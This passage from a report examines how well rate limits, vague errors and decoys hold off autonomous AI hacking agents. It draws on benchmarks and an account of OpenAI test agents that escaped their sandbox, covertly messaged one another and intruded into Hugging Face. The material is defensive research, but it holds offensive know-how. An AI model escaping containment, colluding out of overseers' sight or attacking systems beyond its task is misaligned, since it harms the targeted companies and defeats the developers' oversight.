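A third model fits autonomous attackers better. The attacker keeps trying one defence until it breaks, then moves on to the next, and the broken defence stays broken for that attacker. Each try breaks the defence with probability p and exposes the attacker with probability d. The model does not include time, so a rate limit helps only if it raises d. Uniform errors would help if they lower p.

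In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defences. Each defence takes an average of 20 tries to break, and each try has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker. Lohn puts the chance of at least one breach at just under 5%. If the defender doubles the number of defences, the tries needed for each or the detection rate, any one of these changes cuts that chance to about one in 100 million.

These figures are too optimistic because the formula gives every attacker the average number of tries, and some will be lucky. In the example, a try is as likely to expose the attacker as to break the defence, so an attacker has roughly a 50% chance of getting past each defence unseen and about a 1 in 33,000 chance of getting past all fifteen. Out of 100,000 attackers, a handful would get through, so a breach is almost certain. Allowing for luck, the defender needs about 22 defences to bring the risk back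 under 5%. Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since seven more defences are few compared with 100,000 attackers.

But the correction changes which improvement is best. Doubling the detection rate from 5% to 10% leaves a risk of about 1%, while doubling the number of defences to 30 cuts it to about 0.02%.

Lohn doesn't conclude from these models that AI favours defenders overall. A companion review of the arguments on both sides, Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), finds the subject too varied for a single answer.

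### The limit of 100 failures

For logins, the usual reference in the United States is *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the government's technical standards agency. Its chapter on *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts on one account with the same authenticator, such as a password or a device that generates codes. After that, the site has to disable the authenticator, and the owner has to register it again.

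The guideline sets the limit at 100 guesses because a higher number makes a lucky guess more likely and a lower one forces more owners to recover their accounts. Its example is a six-digit code, which has a million possible values, so 100 guesses have a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Agencies may set a lower limit. For codes sent to a phone, requesting a new code doesn't reset the count, because an attacker could then get another 100 guesses with each request.

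A successful login normally resets the count, so the rule limits only consecutive failures. An account whose owner logs in every day can receive far more than 100 wrong guesses over a year.

Passwords need a further rule because people choose predictable ones. NIST requires sites to reject passwords on a list of common ones, and says the list should be long enough to cover what an attacker would probably guess before reaching the limit on attempts. A much longer list adds little protection, since the limit stops the attacker first.

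For fingerprints and faces, NIST combines a delay with a lockout. A system without protection against fakes may allow five failures. It must then impose a wait of at least 30 seconds before each further try and stop after 50 failures in total. The last 45 tries therefore take at least 22 minutes. NIST also requires that a stranger match by chance no more than once in 10,000 tries, so a stranger who makes 50 tries gets in at most about 0.5% of the time.

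Long secrets don't need a rate limit. NIST requires one for secrets sent to a phone only if they are shorter than 64 bits. At the Perplexity agent's 60 requests a second, guessing a 64-bit secret would take about five billion years on average.

### Attacks that need few queries

Rate limits work well against guessing because guessing takes many tries. Many other attacks described earlier need far fewer. The table shows the effect of a limit of ten requests a minute, assuming that it counts everything the attacker sends and that defenders again take an hour on average to notice.

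| Goal | Queries | Time at 10 a minute | Chance of staying unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file path in an error message | 1 | Immediate | Almost 100% |
| Find a ten-letter table name through yes/no replies | 50 | 5 minutes | 92% |
| Compare the response times for two usernames | 900 | 1.5 hours | 22% |
| Decrypt a block with a padding oracle | 2,048 | 3.4 hours | 3% |
| Run Bleichenbacher's attack on the most revealing servers | 10,000 | 17 hours | About 1 in 17 million |
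| Guess a six-digit code that never changes | 500,000 | 35 days | Practically none |

The limit makes no practical difference to the first two attacks. Lowering it far enough to stop them would also stop ordinary visitors, who may send dozens of requests to load one page. The defender has to remove the file path from the error message and parameterise the database query.

An attacker that does most of its work in advance, like the system Google found in November, may also need only a handful of requests to the real target. It can do that work on a private copy of the software, where no rate limit applies.

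### 17,600 actions at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in finding and exploiting software flaws, when the agents escaped their test environment. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the exercises, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, thought they mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored.

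Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), reconstructs about 17,600 of the agents' actions. The first was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, according to the timeline's summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). That is an average of 2.7 actions a minute over four and a half days.

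The number of actions per day ranged from 1,130 on the last day to 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Even that Saturday averaged only about five a minute. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for only about two and a half days, according to a passage quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. If every action had fallen within that time, the average would still be just under five a minute, which many rate limits would allow.

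However, the number of actions doesn't show how many requests Hugging Face's servers received. The company recovered the actions from logs on an outside machine that the agents were using as a base, and one command there might send thousands of requests to Hugging Face or none. The total also leaves out anything the company couldn't recover, and a daily average hides bursts. *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, describes all 17,600 actions as being against Hugging Face's infrastructure, but logs from an outside machine don't support that.

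The figure therefore can't show whether any particular rate limit would have blocked the intrusion, but it does show that a long, successful intrusion doesn't need many decisions a minute. A defender who watches only for floods of traffic could miss one like it.

Wijk and colleagues found that the work was also spread across about 700 agents, averaging some 25 recorded actions each. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the actions came from a "swarm of short-lived sandboxes", meaning temporary, isolated computing environments. A limit applied separately to each source would probably have counted few actions from any one of them.

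The agents also pooled their results. They were supposed to work in isolation but found a way to post messages to one another, and some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to get information for the group. Lohn's learning model assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, so each has to break every defence for itself. When agents do share, a reply to one can help hundreds, and a limit on each agent's queries no longer limits what the group learns.

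### Failed tries and slow alarms

Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the 17,600 actions failed. According to Hugging Face, agents let an attacker test many more paths and replace a failed one faster, and they also leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. In the models above, each failed try gives defenders another chance to detect the attack. ZURB's *An AI Agent Just Hacked a Real Company. Here’s Your Homework* draws on the company's account to point out that thousands of failures can also hide the few actions that matter.

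Hugging Face did detect the intrusion. Its monitoring uses a language model to sort security alerts, and the link between several alerts revealed the compromise. But according to Recorded Future, the system didn't rate the finding as serious enough to alert the response team in time. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. In the detection arithmetic, λ has to count only attacks that somebody acts on, so an alert left unread over a weekend doesn't add to it.

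Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial AI models, but they would not process real attack commands, so it ran an open model on its own computers. The open model finished in hours work that the company says would usually take days.

OpenAI may have had earlier chances to stop the agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

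### What a try costs the attacker

A human attacker can lose an afternoon to a dead end. Recorded Future argues that the Hugging Face agents got as far as they did because they lost little with each failure and could try again at once. According to a commentary in CyberScoop, defences that rely on attackers giving up after a few tries have to change, because an agent can keep trying until its budget runs out.

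How much of that budget a query uses depends on whether the model has to read the reply. In a padding oracle attack, an ordinary program can sort the replies at almost no cost, because they have only two possible values. Having the model read all 2,048 replies would cost about $20, assuming one cent per call. But the model does have to interpret an unfamiliar error message and choose what to do next. Rate limits hardly affect the cost of these calls, since a waiting agent doesn't have to call the model and can work on another target meanwhile. Anything that makes the agent need more tries that the model has to interpret raises the cost of the attack.

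Getting new addresses and accounts also takes money or effort. A limit on each account protects a site roughly in proportion to how hard it is for an attacker to open another. If accounts are free, an attacker can get round the limit by opening more of them, but this takes more money or effort if the site charges for accounts or verifies each customer.

Agents also work faster, which gives defenders less time to notice an attack. *I keep thinking about these 17,600 attempts* (Lorica, 2026) cites an intrusion in which AI did an estimated two weeks of human work in less than ten hours. If defenders took a day on average to notice, a two-week attack would have about a one in a million chance of going unnoticed, and a ten-hour attack would have a 66% chance. A rate limit can give defenders back some of that time, but only for the parts of an attack that consist of many requests to the target.

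The Hugging Face intrusion is a poor guide to what such an attack would cost a criminal, because OpenAI was paying for the computing, had reduced the models' tendency to refuse, and was using a research prototype that it never meant to release. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* reports that, by OpenAI's account, the models used substantial computing resources just looking for a way onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 of model credits to investigate the incident. But the price of a given level of model ability has been falling, so a limit that makes an attack too expensive this year may not do so next year.

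## How AI agents fare with less feedback

The effect of limiting an agent's attempts depends on how much it learns from each one. Nobody appears to have published a trial that measures this directly by changing only the error responses, keeping the model, target and budget the same, and comparing attack success rates.

Testing how error responses affect agents need not be expensive. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a drop in the success rate from 60% to 30% takes about 40 runs with each kind of error response, and detecting a drop from 50% to 40% takes nearly 400 with each. One recent test of agents on websites cost about $2 a run. At that price, the larger trial would cost around $1,500.

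The existing evidence is indirect. It comes from tests that varied some other kind of feedback, and from studies of why agents fail.

### The same tasks with and without a score

The test closest to the missing trial is about finding flaws in software. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the source code of real programs and asked for an input that would make a program take a particular branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in its code. Each of the 60 tasks had two versions, one in which the agent had only the code and one in which it could also submit inputs to a checker that scored how close each came to reaching the branch.

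Seven models, all using Claude Code, tried every task once in each version. They solved 36.4% of the tasks with the score and 19.3% without it.

| Model | Solved with score (of 60) | Solved without score (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 33 | 30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 25 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21 | 5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 21 | 5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 18 | 9 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 1 |

The score helped agents find the right part of the program and then satisfy the condition there. Without it, some agents stopped at a near miss because they couldn't tell that they had missed.

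The models that did best without the score also lost the least when it was withheld. GLM-5.1 lost 13 of its 14 successes. Qwen3.8-Max lost three of 33, which could be chance, since each model tried each task only once. If this pattern holds for attacks, withholding feedback will hinder the strongest attackers least and will become less useful as models improve. More computation also made up for some of the missing feedback. At a high reasoning setting, GLM-5.1 solved 11 tasks without the score.

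How much the score helped also depended on the software around the model. Under a different agent program, Terminus 2, five of the models averaged 7.2% with the score and 3.2% without it.

These results are good evidence that feedback matters to agents, but weak evidence of how much a vaguer web error would matter. The agents had the source code and no live target. The version without a score also gave them less feedback than a uniform error would, because they couldn't tell even when they had succeeded. The score, however, was probably more helpful than most error messages. It resembles the confidence scores that make image classifiers much easier to fool.

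A second benchmark, *BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026), tests whether agents can get past the security software on a computer, and it compared kinds of feedback directly. Detailed feedback helped agents improve after a failure and a bare pass or fail did not, though the numbers of runs were small.

### Ten web challenges

The security companies Wiz and Irregular tested agents on websites, whose replies a defender can change. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* describes ten lab sites, each with a flaw modelled on a real incident and a hidden "flag", a unique piece of text that proves the break-in worked. In tests in mid to late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine of the ten challenges. A success cost under $1 on average in six of the nine and between $1 and $10 in the other three. The report does not give the number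 of runs.

In the three more expensive challenges, between 30% and 60% of runs succeeded. At 30%, an attacker who makes five runs has an 83% chance of at least one success. If vaguer errors halved the rate to 15%, the attacker would need 11 runs for the same chance, and at $2 a run the cost would rise from $10 to $22. Lowering the success rate of each run therefore achieves little unless the site also makes repeated runs difficult.

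A uniform error page can hide the cause of every failure and still reveal a site's software if it is the web framework's standard page. On a site modelled on a bank, an agent identified the framework from a generic "not found" page that contained no secret and no diagnosis. It used the format of the timestamp and the structure of the message, and had the flag within six steps.

The flags made the challenges easier by giving agents a clear sign of success. Without one, the companies observed, agents tended to report false finds and exaggerate minor ones. Real systems contain no flags, so an agent attacking one may waste effort on false successes. But the companies give no figures for this, and they add that an attacker can often define a clear test of success, such as whether a stolen password works.

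Agents also did worse when they had to choose among many sites. Given the whole domain that hosted the challenges, they found fewer flags, and each flag cost two to two and a half times as much. The replies were no vaguer than before, so this result reflects the larger search.

The companies also describe a real server that showed visitors only a blank "not found" page. An agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour without getting in. Its instructions included a few directories that investigators had already found (three according to Irregular, about five according to Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*), and it kept working on those. A human investigator then tried a list of 350,000 possible page addresses. In about five minutes the investigator found an administration page open to the internet and logged in with the default password.

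The blank page is an extreme case of an uninformative reply, but the agent probably failed because it started from misleading hints. The blank page didn't stop the human, because the server still responds differently to a page that exists than to one that doesn't. With a limit of ten requests a minute, trying the full list would have taken 24 days.

A rate limit can stop a simple tool from finding flaws. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a per-address limit took effect partway through several multi-step tests, and an automated scanner missed three kinds of flaw that the researchers had expected it to find. An AI agent might have waited or switched to another address.

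### Starting without a description of the flaw

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 40 critical flaws in real web applications, in two versions. In the "one-day" version, the agent gets the short published description of the flaw. In the "zero-day" version, it gets little more than the site's address and a list of possible goals, such as reading a secret database table. With this limited information, it has to find the flaw by interacting with the site.

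In the original tests, GPT-4o ran in three agent programs, with five tries per task and up to 30 steps per try. The paper gives the best success rate as 13%, but says in one place that this was with a description and in another that it was without one. *CyberEvolver* (2026) reports the best original results as 10% without a description and 12.5% with one.

Later systems did far better. *PenForge* (2026), which creates specialised agents as it works, solved 12 of the 40 tasks without a description, with five tries per task. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90%. In November, *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) reported results for several agent programs running the same model, GLM-5.2, with one try per task.

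| Agent program | Solved without a description (of 40) | Solved with a description (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, a plain loop of reasoning and acting | 20 | 34 |
| OpenCode | 26 | 35 |
| DoGNAVY-Exploit, with several agents in parallel | 39 | 40 |

The plain agent solved 14 fewer tasks when it started with little information, but better organisation removed nearly all of that shortfall. A defender therefore can't count on an agent's ignorance of a flaw.

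These results don't show how vaguer errors would affect agents, because the applications kept their ordinary replies in both versions. The flaws date from mid-2024, and Shi and colleagues warn that benchmarks of this kind leak into the training data of newer models, so a 2026 model may have been trained on some of the descriptions. The early results are also less reliable because, according to *CyberEvolver*, agents could pass one type of task without attacking the application.

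In Zhu and colleagues' logs, one agent tried to reach an application at the wrong port (the number that identifies a service on a computer), got a connection error, corrected the number and went on to succeed. The error message came from the agent's own software, not from a website, so a defender can't change it.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found that agents able to exploit a flaw on a lone machine often struggled when harmless machines surrounded it. No model succeeded when the target was protected by an up-to-date web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests before they arrive. The firewall result is stronger evidence for blocking requests than for hiding errors.

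### 400 runs against one machine

Most studies try each task a handful of times. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, Erdem (2026) ran each of four models 100 times in March 2026 against a deliberately vulnerable machine. The machine had a web shop with an injection flaw, a remote login with a weak password and a file server open to anyone. Each run had up to 25 steps.

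| Model | Broke into all three services | What happened in the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 8 quit early, 7 ran out of steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | An outage at the model's provider cut 39 short |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 23 ran out of steps, 21 declared the job finished too soon |
| qwen2.5-coder:14b | 25 | 52 declared the job finished too soon, 20 quit early, 3 ran out of steps |

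Claude's 61 is a poor measure of its ability, because every run that the outage didn't cut short succeeded.

Gemini's eight early exits are the clearest case of missing feedback stopping an attack. The machine ignored pings, the small test messages that check whether a computer is there, so the scanning tool reported that the host seemed to be down and the agent gave up. Gemini got past the same obstacle in the other 92 runs. Ignoring pings did not affect anyone who used the machine properly.

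Vaguer replies would probably also have hurt the 33 runs that ran out of steps, since wasted tries would have made them reach the limit sooner. Such replies would hardly have mattered in the 73 runs where an agent declared the job finished too soon, usually after breaking into one or two services.

The study used small or older models on an easy target, and its software pushed a model onwards whenever the model repeated itself. It therefore can't show how a strong agent copes with a hard target that gives little feedback. Defenders may still have very little time, because the first successful break-in usually came 15 to 30 seconds into a run. If they take an hour on average to notice an attack, they would catch fewer than one in 100 before that point.

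### Why agents fail

In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five systems running GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. They traced 42% to capability gaps, such as a missing tool or a badly formed command. The other 58% came from failures of planning and memory, such as losing track of a password found earlier or committing too soon to one line of attack.

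In tests of this diagnosis, better tool documentation raised one system's success on 104 web challenges from 27% to 38%, and a method for estimating the difficulty of each line of attack cut the share of planning failures from 58% to 27%. The mix of failures also depended on the task. Capability gaps accounted for 68% of failures on the web challenges, which usually take one to three steps, while planning accounted for 79% on a network of five machines.

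Vaguer replies could make an agent commit to the wrong line of attack more often, because it would have less evidence for choosing. The improved system that Deng and colleagues built may be more affected than older ones, since it uses the strength of its evidence to decide when to stop exploring and attack. Vaguer replies wouldn't make an agent forget a password or lack a tool.

*From Assistant to Agent* covers 360 runs by three systems, PentestGPT, PentestAgent and EnIGMA, each with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. Each run targeted one of 20 known flaws, and the agent had the flaw's catalogue number but no source code. The best combination, PentestAgent with GPT-5.1, solved half the tasks within three tries. The researchers labelled each of the 291 failed runs with every cause that applied. The last column below is inferred from their descriptions, because they didn't vary the targets' replies.

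| Cause | Share of failed runs | Would vaguer replies make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't turn knowledge of the flaw into a working attack | 80.8% | Probably, because a diagnosis can show what to fix |
| Repeated a step that had already failed | 66.7% | Not much, because the agent was already ignoring replies |
| Assumed tools or files that weren't available | 56.4% | Mostly not, because the agent's own computer reports these errors |
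| Drifted away from the right line of attack | 56.0% | Probably |
| Misjudged whether it had succeeded | 49.8% | Probably |
| Aimed at the wrong part of the target | 42.6% | Probably, because replies help to identify the right part |

The first cause is the most common, and in some of these cases the agent was already getting little feedback. One agent chose the right part of a target but kept sending malformed requests, and the server returned either nothing or a redirect to the login page. A specific error message might have helped it. In another run, repeated timeouts led the agent to check its connection and guess at protocols, and it never returned to the attack.

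Many agents fail even with good feedback. *From Assistant to Agent* found that three-quarters of the runs that drifted also repeated failed steps, and *From Capabilities to Performance* (2025) found that agents kept sending malformed commands even when corrective feedback was available. Defenders gain little by withholding messages that an agent wouldn't have used. But newer models may use error messages better, in which case vague ones would hinder them more. With a newer model, the share of failed runs with repeated mistakes fell from 76% to 39% for PentestAgent but rose from 52% to 82% for PentestGPT.

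The systems claimed 132 successes, but the researchers accepted only 69. Some claims rested on guesses or on evidence that proved nothing. In one run, PentestGPT received a server error and carried on as if its command had worked. Vague replies could cause more mistakes like this and waste an attacker's time. But some of the rejected claims may matter less outside a test, because the researchers also rejected results an agent reached by an unrelated route, which a criminal would accept.

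### What an agent can learn elsewhere

The argument for reducing feedback starts from the premise that an attacking agent depends on the target's replies. The best objection to this premise is that an agent can get much of what it needs elsewhere.

Published descriptions of flaws are the easiest source of information, as the plain agent's results on CVE-Bench show. Erdem cites an earlier study in which GPT-4 exploited 87% of known flaws with the published description and 7% without it. GPT-4's gain and the plain agent's gain on CVE-Bench are both larger than the 17 points that the score added in *SWE-Test*, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

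Agents can also practise on their own computers. *FORGE* (2026) describes agents that took 603 publicly known flaws, built small test applications containing 424 of them, and triggered 409, at an average cost of $1.50 per flaw. Triggering a flaw in a purpose-built application is easier than attacking a real site, but the real site's owner does not see the practice.

The strongest models can do difficult work in private, without sending any queries to a target. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested whether agents could turn known bugs in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, into full attacks. Only one publicly available model managed to run code of its choice, and on only one of the 41 bugs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a research model not then open to the public, did so on 18.

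Agents can also find unknown flaws this way. In a separate part of *SWE-Test*, five models worked for 12 hours on each of 11 programs, with the source code and a tool that showed which parts of the code their inputs reached. They found 13 confirmed bugs in six of the programs. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, while working on other tasks, found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular open-source program for generating images and other media.

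Keeping source code private helps defenders, but perhaps less than it used to. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) argues that AI-written programs tend to repeat the same mistakes, so an attacker can guess likely flaws from what a site's pages let a user do. In one case study, the guesses covered two of the four kinds of flaw that a scanner found. The researchers confirmed guesses by watching for delays, errors and limits on requests, so this last step still depended on the site's replies.

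The first premise still holds only for that last step. A private copy shows an agent how a product behaves, but not which version a particular site runs, how its owner configured it, what accounts it has or what the owner added. The agent needs replies from the site to learn those details, though perhaps not many. Identifying one product among 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits of information, which is ten yes/no replies at best, and in the bank challenge one "not found" page was enough.

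Agents also don't always look beyond the site they are attacking. In the Wiz and Irregular tests, the one challenge that all three models failed required searching public code for leaked credentials, but the agents kept attacking the site directly. A year later, the agent that attacked Perplexity did search public code, so defenders probably can't rely on agents to overlook it.

An agent's prior knowledge helps least against software that only one organisation runs, such as a company's own web application, which has no public copy and no published list of flaws. Its error messages may be the agent's best source of information, so hiding them should hinder agents most against this kind of software.

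### Security through obscurity

Engineers use "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism, to describe protection that works only as long as attackers don't know how a system works. The classic statement against it is from 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Software designers apply the same rule to whole systems.

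By that standard, hiding error messages looks like a weak defence. A database flaw is just as dangerous behind a generic error page, and an agent that has practised on a copy of the software may know what the hidden message would have said. Hiding errors can also do harm, because a site owner who sees no leaked errors may think the flaw less urgent and put off the repair, and an outside researcher may not notice the flaw and report it. This criticism is stronger now that agents can read public code and build test copies for a few dollars.

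Supporters of hiding errors reply that it is meant to add to other protections, not replace them. Kerckhoffs's rule limits what a system's security may depend on, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the rest. A site with parameterised queries and a firm limit on failed logins doesn't become less secure by also hiding its file paths, and hiding them makes an attacker without a copy of its software work harder.

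Error messages can also reveal actual secrets, such as the names of a site's users or the passwords in its configuration file, which public documentation doesn't contain. A uniform login error protects this kind of information, so the criticism that it is security through obscurity hardly applies. That criticism fits better when the hidden message describes how widely used software works.

A defender can tell the two situations apart by asking whether the system would still be safe if every error message were public. By this test, ASP.NET sites were unsafe in September 2010 until they installed Microsoft's patch.

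## Misleading replies instead of silent ones

A site can also give an attacker false information. For example, when an agent requests a configuration file, the site can return a made-up one containing a made-up password. While uniform errors and delays only withhold information, a false reply gives the agent a false belief that it may act on for its next hundred tries.

A false reply can also expose the agent. If the reply includes a made-up password, anyone who tries it is probably an intruder, because ordinary visitors have no reason to use it. A honeypot is a decoy system or page that exists only to attract and observe attackers.

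Deception can also obscure the difference between success and failure, which uniform errors can't hide. If some wrong passwords open a fake account, getting in no longer proves that the password was right. Agents already have trouble judging whether they have succeeded, and fake successes make this harder.

### Why a lie has to stay consistent

If a server answers yes/no questions wrongly at random, the attacker can repeat each question and take the majority answer. Even 40% wrong answers raise the minimum number of queries only about 34-fold. Answering wrongly every time would be worse for the defender, because an attacker who noticed could reverse each answer. To resist repetition, the server has to give the same false answer whenever the attacker repeats a question.

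The agent can also compare answers to different questions. A refusal contains no claims that later replies could contradict, but a fake configuration file might name a database, a user and a password, which must all fit what the agent sees afterwards. The database has to accept the password, contain some tables and keep any changes the agent makes to them. Twenty false facts make 190 pairs that could conflict. Most contain unrelated facts, but the defender doesn't know which pairs the agent will compare.

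How much of an agent's effort a decoy wastes depends on how quickly the agent can tell it is fake. Suppose a site has one real administration page and nine fakes, and the agent tries them in random order. If it needs 50 queries to rule out each fake, it wastes 225 queries on average before it reaches the real page. If it needs only one, it wastes four or five. Even with 90 fakes that each take one query to rule out, it would waste only 45 on average.

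Real agents do make such checks. In tests reported in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026), an attacking agent noticed that a debugging page returned the same secret even for requests that should have failed, and concluded that it couldn't trust the page. But agents don't always act on their doubts. One found that a leaked administrator password was a decoy when the login failed, but still reported a planted key from the same file as genuine. Developers can also build agents to suspect decoys from the start, so results against unsuspecting agents may overstate the protection decoys provide.

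### AgentTrap against eight agents

An October 2026 test in *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) compared false replies with no defence. The web application had a real page with an SQL injection flaw and a separate decoy page. Ordinary visitors were unlikely to find the decoy, but an agent mapping the site could. The real page worked normally throughout, and an attack succeeded if the agent used the flaw to retrieve a planted flag.

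The researchers tested three versions of the decoy. The first, fixed deception, always gave the same false reply. The second, fixed escalation, adapted its replies and, after three interactions, tried to get the agent to hand over its own API key (the password that gives the agent access to its language model). The third, AgentTrap itself, waited for signs that the agent was pursuing the decoy before asking for the key. A language model wrote its replies, using the agent's earlier requests and the current state of the real application to keep them consistent.

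Eight publicly available agents each ran three times with each of two language models, for a total of 48 runs per condition.

| Agent | No defence | Fixed deception | Fixed escalation | AgentTrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | 6 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| PentestAgent | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| PentestGPT | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Strix | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Code, AIDA, pentest-ai and PentAGI (each) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
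| All successes, of 48 | 46 | 44 | 43 | 38 |

AgentTrap cut the success rate from 96% to 79%. If all the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, but they weren't quite independent because each pairing of agent and model ran three times. The differences between the three decoys are too small to rank them.

Four of the eight agents accounted for the whole drop in successes, and CAI alone accounted for half of it. Five of the eight lost successes were in runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which failed all six of its runs in CAI and PentestAgent. But it succeeded in all nine of its runs in pentest-ai, PentAGI and Strix, so the software around the model also mattered.

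Claude Code succeeded in all 24 of its runs, with or without a decoy. An attacker can choose which agent to use, so that result is probably a better measure of the protection AgentTrap offers than the average is.

The decoy obtained the agent's API key in nine of the 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent. CAI's model revealed the key when the request looked like an ordinary part of the attack, even though its instructions tell it to look for malicious content in replies. The models in Claude Code, AIDA and PentestGPT recognised the request as an attempt to steal the key and refused. Strix runs its tools in an isolated environment that can't reach the key.

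### A decoy that grows

A separate team, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), got a much larger effect with *AgentSnare*. They used 15 of the web applications in CVE-Bench and four models, all running in PentestGPT. Each of the 60 pairings of model and application got three tries of up to 200 actions. At least one try succeeded in 29 pairings without a defence, in 29 with 13 fixed decoys planted in advance, and in none with AgentSnare.

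The fixed decoys failed because they gave agents nothing further to follow. Agents ignored six because the decoys didn't fit what they were investigating, and dropped five after one or two checks. In the other two cases, the agent already had a working route and stayed on it.

AgentSnare builds its decoy while the agent explores. Hints on the site point to a fake login for maintenance staff that opens a fake operating system. When the agent looks at something new, a small language model generates it. Ordinary software checks the result against a record of everything generated so far and rejects it if it conflicts. The software answers later questions from the record, so a file that the agent deletes stays deleted.

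Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. With no defence, their attacker could break into 6 of the 15 applications. It still broke into four when a larger commercial model improvised every reply without the record, but into only one when the same model had the record. It broke into none when the full system was in place. The numbers are small, but they support the argument about consistency.

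About half of the agents' actions went to decoys, and 648 of their 724 claims of success were based on evidence from the decoy. The real application stayed reachable and the agents kept sending it some requests, so the absence of successful attacks may depend partly on the cap of 200 actions. An attacker allowed more actions might still get in.

### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh and colleagues went further and cut identified attackers off from the real application. Before an attack, two AI agents read the application's source code, plan fake pages and credentials, and list the places that an attacker is likely to probe. If a client then uses a fake credential, opens a decoy or attacks one of the listed places, a router with fixed rules sends all of that client's later requests to an isolated copy of the application that contains a fake secret.

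With Claude Opus 4.8 as the attacker, this defence cut break-ins from 26 to 5 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks. With ARTEX, an attack framework that criminals and spies used in real intrusions this year, it cut them from 20 to none, although only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. The researchers had designed the defence on those 40 tasks, so they are a less fair test than a set of 20 new ones, where it cut ARTEX's break-ins from 15 to none.

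In 26 of these 60 defended ARTEX tasks, the attack worked, but on the copy. The router usually needed only five or six requests to identify ARTEX. In 28 of the 51 valid runs, it did so from an attack on one of the listed places, without needing a decoy. Roh and colleagues didn't test blocking those clients instead, so the results can't show that moving an attacker is better than blocking it.

Misleading replies may have an advantage over blocks because a block prompts the agent to try something else, such as the new accounts used against Perplexity, while a convincing copy gives it no such cue. But in these tests each attacker had its own entrance, so the router could always identify the attacker's requests. On the open internet, an agent with 290 addresses could look like 290 new clients. At five requests each, it could send about 1,450 requests to the real application before the router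 had identified them all.

### Closing the weakness first

Most of these studies compare deception only with an unprotected application. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) also included a control in which the same application had its weakness fixed and no decoys. The target was a small mock service with a debugging page that leaked a real key. A small model, told which pages to explore, attacked it 20 times in each of three conditions.

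| Debugging page | Stole the records | Caught and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked the real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Replaced with a fake key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

Removing the leak was enough to reduce thefts to zero, so the study doesn't show whether a decoy would help prevent theft where a weakness remains. The fake key did identify the attacker in 19 sessions, which the repair alone couldn't do. In a separate cloud test, the system refused the attacker's valid credential about 0.3 seconds after a login to a decoy, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

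The position of the decoy also mattered. In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi placed decoys beside the real leak, and another small model ignored them and obtained the records within six requests. Ghifiardi tested each kind of decoy in only one session, but an agent with a working route has no need to explore. Replacing the leak with a fake key put the decoy where the agent was already going to look.

### Context bombs

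Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, has used the name "context bomb" for two different things. In its *Context Bombs* (July 2026), the name refers to short texts that trigger a model's own safety rules so that it refuses to continue. One such text, hidden in a decoy, cut the share of runs in which the agent gained full control from 57% to 5%. This method stops an agent instead of misleading it, and Tracebit hadn't tested it on models with their safety training removed.

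The October version is a set of nine lures, including a fake security report, a slow recovery service and files under several layers of encryption. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) reports 773 runs with seven models in a simulated company on Amazon's cloud service. Each agent had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data.

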